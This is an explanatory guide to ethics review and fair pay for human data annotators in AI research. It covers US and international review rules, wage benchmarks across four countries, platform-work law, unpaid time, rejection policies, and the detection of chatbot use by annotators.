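The Common Rule usually does not apply to a US company that takes no federal money, but state law still can. Maryland, for example, extends the federal standards to human-subjects research in the state, whoever pays for it. Institutions that receive HHS money for research with human subjects sign an assurance, a written promise to follow the Common Rule. OHRP announced in early 2026 that it was revising the assurance form, partly to clarify how the rule applies to non-exempt research that HHS conducts or supports.

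Some companies have their own review bodies. Microsoft Research runs a board, and Google DeepMind has a committee for research on human behaviour. Others buy reviews from commercial boards such as WCG. Facebook created an internal review process after a public outcry in 2014 over an experiment that had altered the news feeds of about 689,000 users to see whether emotions spread. Cornell University's board had decided it did not need to review the work because Cornell's researcher had seen only the results. An internal committee can stop a bad study, but its members may depend on the company that wants the findings. A company not covered by the rule also does not have to include an outsider or follow the committee's advice.

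### Annotators and researchers in other countries

The Common Rule applies to research abroad that a US federal agency supports, such as a study with annotators in Nairobi, although the agency can accept local procedures that protect people at least as well. Local law also applies. Kenya, for instance, requires a licence for research, and a team should ask whether it needs one for a task posted online from another country. Shmueli and colleagues argue that researchers in rich countries should consider the ethics of annotation work even where the annotators' country has no system of ethics review.

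The United Kingdom has no general law requiring ethics review of all research on people, though specific laws require it for clinical trials and some research with adults who cannot consent. For other research, the duty comes mainly from universities and funders. The Economic and Social Research Council, which funds social science, expects review of research with human participants but accepts a lighter process for low-risk work. British universities do not share the American list of exemptions, so a British partner cannot rely on an American exemption letter alone. A British team that hires annotators abroad must still follow its university's policy and should check whether the other country also requires approval.

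The European Union regulates clinical trials centrally but leaves most other ethics review to member states and institutions. In Germany, no general law requires review of a survey or a computer-science experiment, although a funder or journal may ask for it. Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, requires applicants to assess their own projects for ethical issues. If part of the work takes place outside the EU, applicants must confirm that a member state would have allowed it. A team established in the EU must also follow the General Data Protection Regulation when it handles its annotators' personal data, even if every annotator lives in Brazil. An ethics board's approval does not replace the legal basis that the regulation requires for using the data.

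China's rules extend further into industry. Its trial measures on science and technology ethics review, in effect since December 2023, cover companies as well as universities and hospitals. They apply to research with human participants, including surveys, and to research that uses personal information. Organisations that work on AI must set up an ethics committee if their research involves sensitive areas. Some systems, such as algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, need a second review by outside experts. International collaborations within the measures' scope must pass the review that each partner's country requires. A foreign team that only hires annotators in China may not count as a collaboration, but Chinese data law can still restrict sending the annotators' personal information abroad.

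### Changes to the US rules in 2025 and 2026

HHS is considering a revision of the Common Rule that would widen the exemptions and make trivial protocol changes easier to review, both of which would help annotation teams. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, September 2026) quotes the government's promise, in its notice, of "a more risk-based application of human subjects protections requirements". Gill, who opposes the plan, also reports that HHS intends to redefine "undue influence". That could matter to crowdworkers who accept unpleasant tasks because they need the money, but nobody can judge it until the text appears. HHS had not published a proposal when Gill wrote, so the 2018 version still applied.

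### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A favourable answer from a board does not make a study ethical. In April 2025 the volunteer moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had been experimenting on its members. Over about four months the team had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that looked like ordinary users. The invented characters included a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts, so that the argument could be tailored to that person.

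Members of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, and the researchers used deltas to measure persuasion, so the members were rating a model's output without knowing it. In the team's draft results, AI comments received deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments.

The team had consulted a university ethics committee in 2024. According to the university, the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The opinion was only advisory, so the researchers could go ahead. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and the team did not tell the members. The moderators also said that the team had switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without asking the committee again.

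The researchers replied that the experiment would have been impossible if people had known about it, and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. Their defence has some merit, because people do behave differently when they know they are arguing with a machine, and covert AI persuasion is a danger worth studying. Yet the same reasoning would excuse almost any deception, and the team could have recruited people who agreed in advance to be misled. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher and promised stricter review, and the team decided not to publish. Under the US rule, the study could not have used the benign-intervention exemption, because nobody had agreed to take part. A board would have had to waive consent, which it should have found hard to justify.

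### The likely outcome for the example study

The example team wants its annotators' ages and countries and will receive the 2,000 conversations in raw form, so both the annotators and the users are human subjects. The study will probably be exempt on two grounds, which a single application can cover. The survey exemption applies to the 40 annotators if they are adults and the team replaces the platform codes with its own and keeps no means of linking the two. The secondary-research exemption applies to the users if the team does not contact them and leaves every identifying detail out of its research files, including the 20 full names and any story that would reveal who someone is.

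The conversations about suicide and abuse are the most likely reason for a different answer. If 60 such conversations each have three raters, annotators will rate disturbing text 180 times. A reviewer may ask the team to remove these conversations or let annotators choose whether to rate them, or may refuse the exemption and send the study to the board. If the team wants to keep the conversations unaltered, it will probably need expedited review and a waiver of the users' consent. According to the Congressional Research Service, a waiver requires that the research pose minimal risk, not harm users' rights or welfare, and be impracticable without the waiver.

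The team could instead get a not-human-subjects determination if the company removed identifying details before handing over the conversations and the team did not ask for ages and countries. Without the ages and countries, it could not compare groups. If it later noticed an odd pattern in the ratings and wanted to ask the annotators about their religion, it would have to go back to the ethics office before sending the question.

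## Choosing a fair rate of pay

An ethics board may ask what annotators will earn, but it seldom sets the rate. No law sets it for most online annotation either, so the team has to choose. If one rating in the example study takes three minutes, an annotator completes 20 an hour, the 6,000 ratings take 300 hours, and a price of $0.40 a rating comes to $8 an hour. This calculation leaves out unpaid time, which can lower the real rate considerably.

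### Why the law seldom sets the price

Minimum-wage laws mainly cover employees. In the United States, the Fair Labor Standards Act sets a minimum wage for employees but not for independent contractors, and most crowdwork platforms require workers to agree that they are contractors. Under that arrangement, the researcher is legally buying finished ratings rather than hours of work.

A court might well decide that an annotator labelled an independent contractor is an employee if the annotator cannot negotiate the price, the platform's software monitors their work, and they can lose their account overnight. But somebody has to bring the case, and an annotator who earns a few dollars from each of many researchers has little reason to.

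In *Amazon Mechanical Turk: Gold Mine or Coal Mine?* (2011), Fort, Adda and Cohen warned NLP researchers, many of whom were praising the platform for its low cost, that its workers earned less than $2 an hour on average. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2018), Hara and colleagues examined records of 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The average client paid over $11 an hour, but lower-paying clients posted far more of the tasks. According to Academe Blog's *Academia and the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research* (2021), studies had typically found that many university researchers in the United States also paid below the federal minimum.

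Some researchers treated such averages as a going rate, but what workers accept when they have few alternatives is poor evidence of what is fair. These researchers cited a survey from 2008–2009, in which workers reported earning under $2 an hour, to justify paying about the same. The survey's authors eventually asked people to stop citing it.

These studies describe Mechanical Turk as it was years ago, so they are not a reliable guide to current pay. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a newer figure from delivery work. About 1,000 workers surveyed in Paris and Bordeaux earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, around a third of the French minimum wage. The figure does not transfer to annotators, who don't have expenses such as bicycle maintenance, but it does show that self-employed workers in a rich country can still earn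 far less than the legal minimum.

### The benchmarks

The legal minimum wage where an annotator lives is the least that a local employer may pay an employee. In the United States the federal minimum is $7.25 an hour, but many states set a higher one, such as $15 in Massachusetts. The United Kingdom's minimum for people aged 21 and over has been £12.71 an hour (about $17) since April 2026. India's rates vary by state and skill, and Delhi's for unskilled work was ₹710 a day in April 2025, about $1 an hour. Kenya's vary by occupation and place. An order of late 2024 set the minimum for a general labourer in Nairobi at about KSh 16,100 a month, roughly $0.55 an hour for a 52-hour week. Governments revise these figures often, so a team should look up the current ones. It should also check which job category applies, because someone who reads English transcripts is probably closer to a clerk than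 to a general labourer.

The NeurIPS Code of Ethics makes this kind of minimum a condition of publishing at the conference. Authors who use crowdsourcing or contract work must pay at least the minimum rate "in the region where the work is carried out", whether or not the annotators are research subjects. The 2026 NeurIPS handbook repeats this wording. It most naturally refers to the annotator's region, but the checklist wording that *BRACE* reproduces refers to the country of the data collector, who could be the researcher. A Massachusetts team would owe an annotator in Nairobi $0.55 an hour if the annotator's location sets the minimum, and $15 if the researcher's does. Paying $15 satisfies both readings.

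A living wage is an estimate of what a worker needs to cover basic costs, regardless of the legal minimum. In October 2025 the Living Wage Foundation, a British charity, announced rates for Britain of £13.45 an hour outside London and £14.80 in London. For data workers, WageIndicator's *AI Runs on Human Labour* (2026) promotes a living wage together with a "living tariff" for the self-employed, who pay for their own equipment and insurance and cannot bill every hour. If a living wage were $3 an hour, costs added 20% and a worker could bill three hours in four, the tariff would be 3 × 1.2 ÷ 0.75, or $4.80. WageIndicator treats the method as open to debate, but it corrects the mistake of assuming that the same hourly sum is worth as much to a contractor as to an employee.

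Some platforms set their own minimum rates. Prolific, which recruits people for research studies, enforces a minimum of £6 or $8 an hour, excluding bonuses, and recommends at least £9 or $12. These rates are easy to apply because they are the same for every annotator, but even the recommended one is well below what a British employer must pay. Vendors may instead adjust pay to the country. Appen, which has more than a million contributors in over 130 countries, promises to pay them above the minimum wage wherever they live, but a vendor could keep such a promise in Nairobi by paying $0.60 an hour.

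Researchers can also ask what rate produces good data. Prolific cites a 2025 study by Aksoy and Nevo on the lowest pay people will accept. It suggests about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and about $16 for half-hour studies, since lower pay tends to attract a narrower group of people. Prolific also cites a 2023 experiment by Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik, in which higher pay reduced drop-out and improved the data, while extra instructions and warnings made no measurable difference. Prolific earns fees on what researchers spend, so it has a reason to favour such findings. Data quality alone also can't determine fair pay, because if people worked just as carefully for $3 an hour, it would justify paying them $3.

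Pay for experts is usually based on roughly what they could earn elsewhere. Mercor, a company that recruits specialists for AI work, reported in 2025 that it paid them about $85 an hour on average. Prolific advises paying more to people in well-paid jobs and to experienced AI annotators. At $100 an hour, expert ratings for the whole example study would cost $30,000. The team could instead have three experts rate 100 of the conversations, which would take 15 hours in total and cost $1,500.

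### One task in four countries

The table uses the figures above to show what the example study's three-minute rating would pay at each country's legal minimum wage. It also compares that wage with Prolific's $8 minimum and with the $15 that a Massachusetts university would owe a local employee.

| Where the annotator lives | Legal minimum per hour | Price of one rating | $8 as a multiple of the minimum | $15 as a multiple of the minimum |
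|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | $7.25 | $0.36 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| United Kingdom | about $17 | $0.85 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| India (Delhi) | about $1 | $0.05 | 8 | 15 |
| Kenya (Nairobi) | about $0.55 | $0.03 | 15 | 27 |

A team that paid only the local minimum wage could buy all 6,000 ratings for about $165 in Nairobi or about $5,100 in London, so "we paid at least the minimum wage" can describe costs that differ thirtyfold. At Prolific's minimum rate, the ratings would cost $2,400 in either city, which is many times the Kenyan minimum and about half the British one. Even the Massachusetts rate, at $4,500, is slightly below the British minimum.

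### Whose minimum wage?

Some crowdwork researchers argue that clients should pay at least the minimum wage where the client is located. Most crowdworkers do the work for money, and many depend on the income, but as contractors they are not legally entitled to a minimum wage. Research ethics often requires more than the law does, and a university would have to pay a student employee $15 an hour to rate the same conversations. Crowdworkers have also asked for the minimum wage.

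I find this argument persuasive as a reason to set a floor, but it is not a complete rule because it makes an annotator's pay depend on where the researcher is based. A team in Texas, where the federal minimum applies, would owe $7.25 an hour for work that costs a Massachusetts team $15. A researcher in Nairobi would owe annotators in London $0.55. The rule only makes sense if the floor is the higher of the researcher's and the annotator's local minimum wages.

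The more common objection is cost. Suppose the example team has only $2,400. At $8 an hour it can afford all 300 hours, but at $15 it can afford only 160, enough for three ratings each of about 1,070 conversations instead of 2,000. If the chatbot served its users well in 70% of conversations, the margin of error on that figure would grow from about 2.0 to about 2.8 percentage points, counting each conversation as one observation. That is a small loss for most purposes, but it would matter more if the team were looking for a failure that occurs in one conversation in 500, because it would expect to see only about two cases instead of four. That would be a good reason to seek a larger budget, but not to pay the annotators less.

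### Can pay be too high?

Ethics boards often worry that pay can be too high. An undue inducement is an offer so attractive that it leads people to take risks they would otherwise refuse, or to hide facts that should exclude them from the study. Some universities cap hourly pay for this reason. Prolific warns that people with little money may feel "forced" to choose a study with a very high reward.

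High pay can be very tempting. At $15 an hour, an annotator in Nairobi would earn $112.50 for 150 ratings done over seven and a half hours, close to a month's pay at the labourer's minimum wage. But the offer can lead someone into a bad choice only if there is something bad about the task. Rating polite questions about train times carries almost no risk, so high pay makes a harmless job a good one. A pay cap meant to protect poor annotators would reduce their income.

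The worry about high pay is stronger when the task could hurt people, as with the 60 conversations about suicide and abuse that the example study might contain. Even then, lowering the pay would not reduce the distress. It would give people less for enduring it, and those who need money most would probably still accept. Payment does not make a task more dangerous, so a board should ask whether it would allow the task if people did it unpaid. If it would not, the team should change the task, for instance by letting annotators skip a conversation without losing money.

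Whether payment blinds people to risk is partly an empirical question. Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness and Ethics of Incentives for Research Participation*, offered patients different sums, up to $500, to join two real clinical trials, and found no evidence that the money acted as an undue inducement. The result is reassuring for annotation but does not settle the matter, because the participants were American patients deciding about medical research, and for most of them $500 was less than a month's income.

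Someone may still hide a recent bereavement to pass a screening question, and higher pay gives them more reason to. A team can reduce this risk by not revealing which answers qualify and by paying the people it turns away.

### One rate or several

Suppose an annotator in London and another in Nairobi rate the same conversation equally well. The two ratings are worth the same to the study, and this is the simplest argument for paying the same for both. A team that pays the annotator in Nairobi less profits from her having worse alternatives.

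A dollar buys more in India and Kenya than in the United States, but not nearly enough more to justify paying annotators the local legal minimum. Prices in India are very roughly a quarter of American prices, and in Kenya about a third. To match what $12 an hour buys in the United States, a team would need to pay about $3 an hour in India and $4 in Kenya, which is three times Delhi's minimum and seven times Nairobi's.

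Another worry is that foreign money distorts local labour markets, for example by drawing nurses or teachers away from jobs that their neighbours need. This could plausibly happen when a vendor employs thousands of full-time staff in one city, but not when a research team hires forty annotators for one day each. Large employers therefore have a better case for local pay scales than research teams do, although a vendor that makes this argument should be able to show which local jobs are at risk.

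Researchers also reasonably fear that high rates attract people who fake a location, expertise or a second account. Paying a single rate across countries, however, often reduces the incentive to lie. If a study pays $15 to annotators in Britain and $2 to those in Kenya, a Kenyan worker can earn more by pretending to be in Britain. With one rate, lying about the country no longer raises anyone's pay, although people will still lie to get into a study that admits only some countries. Extra pay for expertise does create a reason to fake credentials, so researchers should check them, as the *MedFabric* team did when it confirmed its annotators' biomedical backgrounds. Prolific cautions that bonuses tied to performance can also encourage cheating.

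The objection I take most seriously is that a single high rate removes one of the reasons to hire in poorer countries. If an annotator in Nairobi costs as much as one in Boston, some teams will keep hiring in Boston, and the annotator in Nairobi will earn nothing from them. Nobody can say in general how many teams would. But a team that needs Kenyan judgments, for instance about whether a joke about Kenyans is offensive, will hire in Kenya at any of these rates.

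### Convention 193 and the self-employed

Changes in labour law may eventually narrow the gap between contractors and employees. The most ambitious attempt is Convention 193, the treaty on platform work that the International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. It covers online work, and Human Rights Watch lists data labelling as an example. Three of the four countries in the table did not vote for it. The United States voted against it, and the United Kingdom and India abstained. *ILO'S Convention For Platform Workers* (Jaiman and Garg, 2026) discusses India's abstention.

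*The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) quotes the full text of the convention's Article 10, which covers pay. The article's first paragraph requires states to ensure that all platform workers receive what they are due on time and in full, apart from lawful deductions. This protects the agreed price, however low, so a contractor who agreed to $0.03 a rating is due $0.03.

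The Convention's next paragraph covers the minimum wage, but only for workers in an employment relationship. Their pay, not counting tips, may not fall below the applicable minimum, and they are entitled to compensation for work expenses as national law provides. For everyone else, a state "shall give consideration to whether" to provide the same kind of protection, so a government could consider the idea, reject it and still comply. Some summaries miss this distinction. *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*, by MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu, describes the minimum wage as something governments should ensure for platform workers generally, which would be a much larger change.

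De Stefano, who advised the workers' side during the negotiations, still sees the duty to consider extending minimum-wage protection to the self-employed as a clear step forward. Subasinghe, the legal director of an international transport workers' federation, adds that no earlier ILO convention provided for such a possible extension, and that states will have to report on what they did about it. He notes that New York City and British Columbia have already found ways to extend such protections to platform workers who are not employees. The ILO's reporting system may put some pressure on states, but both men have worked for the union side, and it is uncertain whether such a weak duty will raise pay.

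The convention's rules on employment status could matter more to annotators than Article 10(3). Under Article 9, states must ensure that workers are classified correctly, based mainly on how the work is done and paid in practice. De Stefano argues that a worker who cannot negotiate prices, build up clients or choose how to work should not count as self-employed merely because a contract uses the term. Many annotators fit part of that description, but they can usually choose their hours and tasks, which weakens their case for being classified as employees. If they were classified as employees, Article 19 favours the law of the country where the work takes place, which suggests that an annotator in Nairobi would be entitled to the Kenyan minimum wage.

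The convention is not yet binding. According to the law firm Garrigues, it enters into force 12 months after the ILO registers two ratifications, so the earliest possible date is June 2027. In September 2026 unions in Mauritius were still pressing their government to ratify, according to BWI's *Mauritius: Workers intensify push to ratify ILO Convention 193*. MacDonald and colleagues expect dozens of ratifications elsewhere but think the United States is unlikely to ratify.

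### The EU directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive goes further on status, in fewer countries. As Alvarado Caycho (2026), in *EU Platform Work Directive*, explains, the law will presume an employment relationship where the facts indicate that a platform controls and directs the work. The platform then has to prove otherwise, whereas in many countries the worker has had to prove employment. The directive applies to work that people do in the EU even if the platform is based elsewhere. According to Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, a platform falls under it only if it meets four conditions:

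- It provides its service at least partly at a distance, by electronic means.
- It acts at the request of the person who receives the service.
- Organising paid work by individuals is an essential part of what it does.
- It uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them.

An annotation marketplace that uses software to decide who sees which tasks probably meets all four conditions, while a university that emails three former students and pays them by invoice does not. The directive does not set a wage, so an annotator reclassified as an employee would get whatever minimum the country has. Italy, for example, has traditionally relied on collective agreements instead of a statutory minimum, and few of those agreements were written with data labelling in mind.

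Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the December deadline. About ten more states had finished consultations or published plans. Writing the day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. The EU's Court of Justice can fine states that are late, and Stawiska reports that unions fear some countries will use the occasion to weaken existing labour law. Little has therefore changed so far for an annotator in Berlin, and a researcher cannot assume that the platform is paying anyone a minimum wage.

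### A price for the example study

If the example team recruits in all four countries, a single rate of $17 an hour, or $0.85 a rating, is a defensible choice. It meets the legal minimum in Britain and Massachusetts, both readings of the NeurIPS rule and Prolific's recommendation, and it costs about $5,100 before platform fees. A few American cities require more, including Seattle, at over $20 an hour, so the team should check where its annotators live. If the team cannot afford this, it can have people rate fewer conversations.

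The price of $0.85 a rating is based on an estimate that each one takes three minutes. If annotators need five minutes to read and judge a conversation, they earn $10.20 an hour, which breaks the team's own rule.

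## Paying for all the time worked

A team that pays by the rating has to estimate how long a rating takes, and if the estimate is too low, the annotators bear the cost. The effective hourly rate makes that cost visible. It is everything an annotator receives for a job, divided by all the time the job took, including time nobody paid for. For an annotator who completes *n* ratings at a price of *p* each:

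effective hourly rate = *p* × *n* × (1 − *r*) ÷ (*n* × *t* + *u*)

Here *r* is the share of ratings that the team rejects without paying, *t* is the time per rating in hours, and *u* is any other unpaid time in hours, such as reading instructions, taking a test or waiting for work.

### How $12 an hour becomes $7.43

Suppose the example team cannot afford $17 an hour and aims for $12 instead. It estimates that a rating takes four minutes, so it offers $0.80 each and budgets $4,800 for all 6,000 ratings. An average annotator does 150 ratings and expects to earn $120 for ten hours' work.

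In practice the median rating takes six minutes. Annotators also spend 20 minutes on the instructions and a qualification test, and the team rejects 5% of the ratings.

| What the calculation includes | Pay | Time | Effective hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's estimate of 4 minutes a rating | $120 | 10 h | $12.00 |
| The real time of 6 minutes a rating | $120 | 15 h | $8.00 |
| Also the unpaid 20-minute test | $120 | 15 h 20 min | $7.83 |
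| Also 5% of ratings rejected unpaid | $114 | 15 h 20 min | $7.43 |
| Also 90 minutes of waiting for new conversations | $114 | 16 h 50 min | $6.77 |

The table covers only the 40 people who passed the test. If 100 people took it, the other 60 spent a total of 20 hours on it and earned nothing.

Paying $12 an hour for all 600 hours of rating would cost $7,200. Paying the 100 applicants $4 each for the test adds $400, for a total of $7,600, almost 60% more than the original budget. Platform fees are extra, and if they were a third of what annotators receive, the study would cost about $10,100. A team that forgot the fee and had exactly $4,800 to spend could offer only $0.60 a rating, or $6 an hour.

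Even careful researchers underestimate how long a task takes. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid participants $1.25 for a survey about drones that they expected to take five minutes, a rate of $15 an hour. Participants not suspected of using a chatbot spent a median of 372 seconds on the survey pages, so the actual rate was about $12 an hour.

Waiting and searching are harder to measure because they happen outside the task. In their study of Mechanical Turk earnings, Hara and colleagues grouped them as unpaid work with tasks that workers abandon and tasks that clients reject. Workers received nothing for 12.8% of the work recorded. Workers on any platform can lose time to a confusing task that they have to abandon.

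### Why the median flatters the rate

A median of $8 an hour means that about half the annotators earn less. Someone who needs nine minutes for each rating makes $5.33 an hour at the same pay per rating. Annotators may be slow because they are reading in a second language, have a disability, or read the whole conversation before judging it.

A budget based on the median time can also be too small. The figure of 600 hours above is right only if the mean is also six minutes, but a few very long conversations can pull the mean well above the median. If the mean were seven minutes, the 6,000 ratings would take 700 hours, and $7,200 would pay about $10.30 an hour.

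Prolific calculates hourly pay from the median, but at least it uses the time participants actually took. If a researcher offers £2 for a study estimated at 20 minutes, the advertised rate is £6 an hour. If participants typically need 40 minutes, Prolific treats the rate as £3 and tells the researcher to make an adjustment payment. Researchers who leave a study below the minimum can lose access to their accounts. The median is sensible here because one person who leaves a browser tab open over lunch hardly affects it.

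However, the rule only protects the platform's minimum. If the rate is below the researcher's own estimate but at least £6 or $8, Prolific recommends a top-up and does not require one. The example study would pass with its median of exactly $8.00, even though its annotators signed up for $12.

### Setting the price from a pilot

A team can avoid most of this by timing the work before it sets the price:

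1. Run a pilot. Ask five to ten annotators to rate a random sample of the conversations, long ones included, and pay them by the hour. Record the times and also ask the annotators how long they spent, because software may miss time spent on instructions in another window.
2. Multiply the target hourly rate by the mean time. At $12 an hour and six minutes, the price is $1.20 a rating. A team that wants to protect slower people can use the time within which three-quarters of the ratings are finished. If that were eight minutes, the price would be $1.60.
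3. Pay everyone who takes the test, whether or not they pass. A shorter test or fewer invitations will reduce the cost.
4. Check the times again after the first few hundred ratings, annotator by annotator. Recording times is a form of monitoring, so annotators should know about it in advance.
5. If the work takes longer than expected, pay the difference as a bonus without waiting for complaints.

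If the example team had already started paying $0.80 per rating, it would owe a bonus of $0.40 on each of 6,000 ratings, or $2,400, plus $400 for the tests. If it had only $4,800 in total, it could pay for the tests and buy about 3,660 ratings at $1.20, enough to have about 1,220 conversations rated three times each.

Individual bonuses are fairer than a single corrected price, but they are easier to abuse. The annotator who takes nine minutes a rating would earn $180 for 150 ratings at $1.20 and need another $90 to reach $12 an hour. A team that promises such bonuses gives people a reason to work slowly, and it can't easily tell slow reading from a break. A reasonable compromise is to top up everyone within a generous time limit and ask the few people beyond it why they took longer. Prolific's *Dynamic rewards* describes another option, which ties pay to the time spent actively working.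 The researcher then doesn't have to guess how long the work will take, but someone who finishes early earns less than the advertised sum.

*Fair Work* (Whiting, Hugh and Bernstein, 2019) offered researchers a script that they could add to a Mechanical Turk task with one line of code. The script asked workers how long the task had taken, combined their answers and automatically paid bonuses to bring them up to a minimum wage. Its estimates of pay were more accurate than the clients' own, and the times workers reported were close to the observed times. This suggests that asking annotators how long they worked works fairly well, which is useful evidence for teams on any platform.

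### When a team may refuse to pay

Annotators usually aren't paid for a rejected submission. In the example study, rejecting 5% of the ratings would save the team $240 and leave annotators unpaid for 30 hours of work. It could also exclude them from future work. Xu and Malkin admitted only people with an approval rate above 98%, so a worker with 100 tasks on record would lose access to a study like theirs after two rejections.

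Under Prolific's *Who should I reject?*, researchers may reject people who skip crucial questions, fail attention checks, clearly make little effort or finish exceptionally fast. They may not reject someone for being slow, for a technical fault they didn't cause, or for scoring below an accuracy threshold. In the last case, the researcher can leave the answers out of the analysis but still has to pay.

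Prolific defines "exceptionally fast" as three standard deviations below the mean time. If ratings take six minutes on average with a standard deviation of two minutes, the cut-off is zero, so no one can be fast enough to meet it. A team worried about speed should therefore look for other signs of careless work, such as identical scores for 50 conversations in a row.

The rule about accuracy matters most for ratings. If two annotators rate a chatbot's reply as helpful and a third does not, the third may have noticed something the others missed. Paying only for ratings that agree with the majority teaches annotators to guess what others will say, which also makes the data less reliable.

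Someone other than the person who rejected the work should hear appeals. On Prolific, annotators first write to the researcher and, if they get no satisfactory answer within seven days, to Prolific's support team. If Prolific overturns the rejection, it pays the reward and the annotator's standing does not suffer. If it upholds the rejection, the decision is final unless the annotator has new evidence, and the annotator may not be notified. A research team can do better by giving a specific reason when it rejects work and having a second member check each rejection.

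### Suspected chatbot use

Researchers increasingly suspect annotators of pasting in chatbot answers. This is a serious problem for a study of human opinion, because the team would be using one model to measure another. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected free text through crowdsourcing, 44 had seen chatbot use in their data. About 39% of those 44 had rejected submissions because of it, the same share had blocked workers, and seven researchers had withheld payment.

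The evidence behind these decisions was often weak. The most common signs were a style that seemed AI-like and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that it is "not yet feasible" to reliably tell human answers from chatbot-assisted ones in crowdsourced text. Speed is a particularly doubtful sign. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the people they suspected of using a chatbot took longer than everyone else, with a median of 606 seconds against 372, although the difference was not statistically significant.

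To detect chatbot use, Xu and Malkin looked for participants who copied the survey's text and pasted in long passages from elsewhere, and they also asked participants directly. These measures flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, but nobody knows how many were flagged correctly. Two people who judged the same answers by eye cleared 11 of the flagged participants and suspected six who had not been flagged. The team paid everyone, including the participants it suspected.

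Prolific sells a detector that looks at behaviour such as pasting and switching tabs. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, reports that 98.7% of its flags for chatbot-written text were correct and that it wrongly flagged 0.6% of genuine answers. The share of correct flags depends on how common cheating is. Suppose 20 answers in 1,000 come from a chatbot and the detector catches them all. It would also flag about six genuine answers, so nearly a quarter of the flags would be wrong.

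A separate check for AI agents that fill in whole surveys made no mistakes on 125 people and 125 agent runs. But a true error rate of about 2.4% could still produce no errors among 125 people. The people also had some of the highest approval ratings on the platform, which probably made them easy to recognise as human. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that Prolific both built the tool and funded the research.

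Behavioural checks can also penalise careful work. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI generated responses in my study* advises against using the chatbot check when participants have to look things up, because tab-switching is then part of the task. An annotator in the example study who searches the web to check a train time the chatbot gave would look much like someone cheating. Prolific describes a flag as a signal for the researcher to review, not a decision.

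Northeastern University's *Guidance Preventing Bots and Fraudulent Responses in Online Studies* (2026) suggests sorting submissions into almost certain fraud, ambiguous cases and apparently genuine answers. Impossible completion times, duplicate identifiers or a burst of near-identical submissions would put someone in the first group. The university warns that wrongly refusing to pay a real participant is an ethical harm, and tells researchers to follow the conditions in their consent form. If the form did not forbid chatbots, a team has little basis for withholding pay from someone who used one to tidy their grammar.

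The best policy for ambiguous cases is to pay and leave the answers out of the analysis. This can reward fraud, and on a platform where four in five participants look suspicious, a team could spend most of its budget on answers it doesn't use. It can limit the loss by checking each person's first ten ratings, which cost $12 at the corrected price, before offering the other 140. Paying regardless also gives participants less reason to lie. Xu and Malkin told participants that admitting chatbot use would not affect their pay, and 38.8% of those on Mechanical Turk admitted it. Nobody on Prolific did, so the promise does not get everyone to admit it.

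### When a vendor stands in between

A researcher who hires a vendor often sees only the price of the finished work. Suppose a vendor offers the example team its 6,000 ratings for $12,000. That is $20 for each of the 600 hours, but the annotators could be receiving $8 an hour.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (September 2025) gives the fullest recent account of what such jobs pay in the United States. AWU-CWA is a union for workers at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and its contractors, and TechEquity is an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 data workers, who named 28 vendors, and interviewed 15 of the workers. The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median number of paid hours was 29 a week.

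Many respondents also worked unpaid hours. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight, but only 30% were paid when no tasks were available. More than half (53%) were not paid for tests to qualify for work, and 26% were not paid for training. Someone who is paid $15 an hour for 29 hours and spends eight more hours waiting without pay earns about $11.76 an hour overall.

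Time limits can have the same effect. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task said the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker described spending ten minutes on a video and being paid for five, which halved the hourly rate. Almost a third had been suspended, usually without pay. One worker recalled a colleague who waited two years to recover nearly $1,000 from a suspended account.

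The percentages are not reliable estimates for the whole industry. AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with grievances, and one stated aim of their questionnaire, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, was to support organisations "working to build worker power". Some of the figures also conflict. For example, the share of independent contractors is 23% in one place and 19% in another. The reports of individual practices are still credible, because workers at several vendors described them in similar terms and a client can check for each one.

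There are fewer figures from Kenya. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, interviewed data workers in Nairobi for the technology news site 404 Media and describes a workforce that often earns a few dollars a day. His main interviewee, Michael Geoffrey Asia, is secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP news agency report, quotes the group's vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi, who complained of very long hours and sometimes no pay at all. It also reports that Remotasks, a subsidiary of the vendor Scale AI, pays around one US cent for tasks that can take several hours. Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates.

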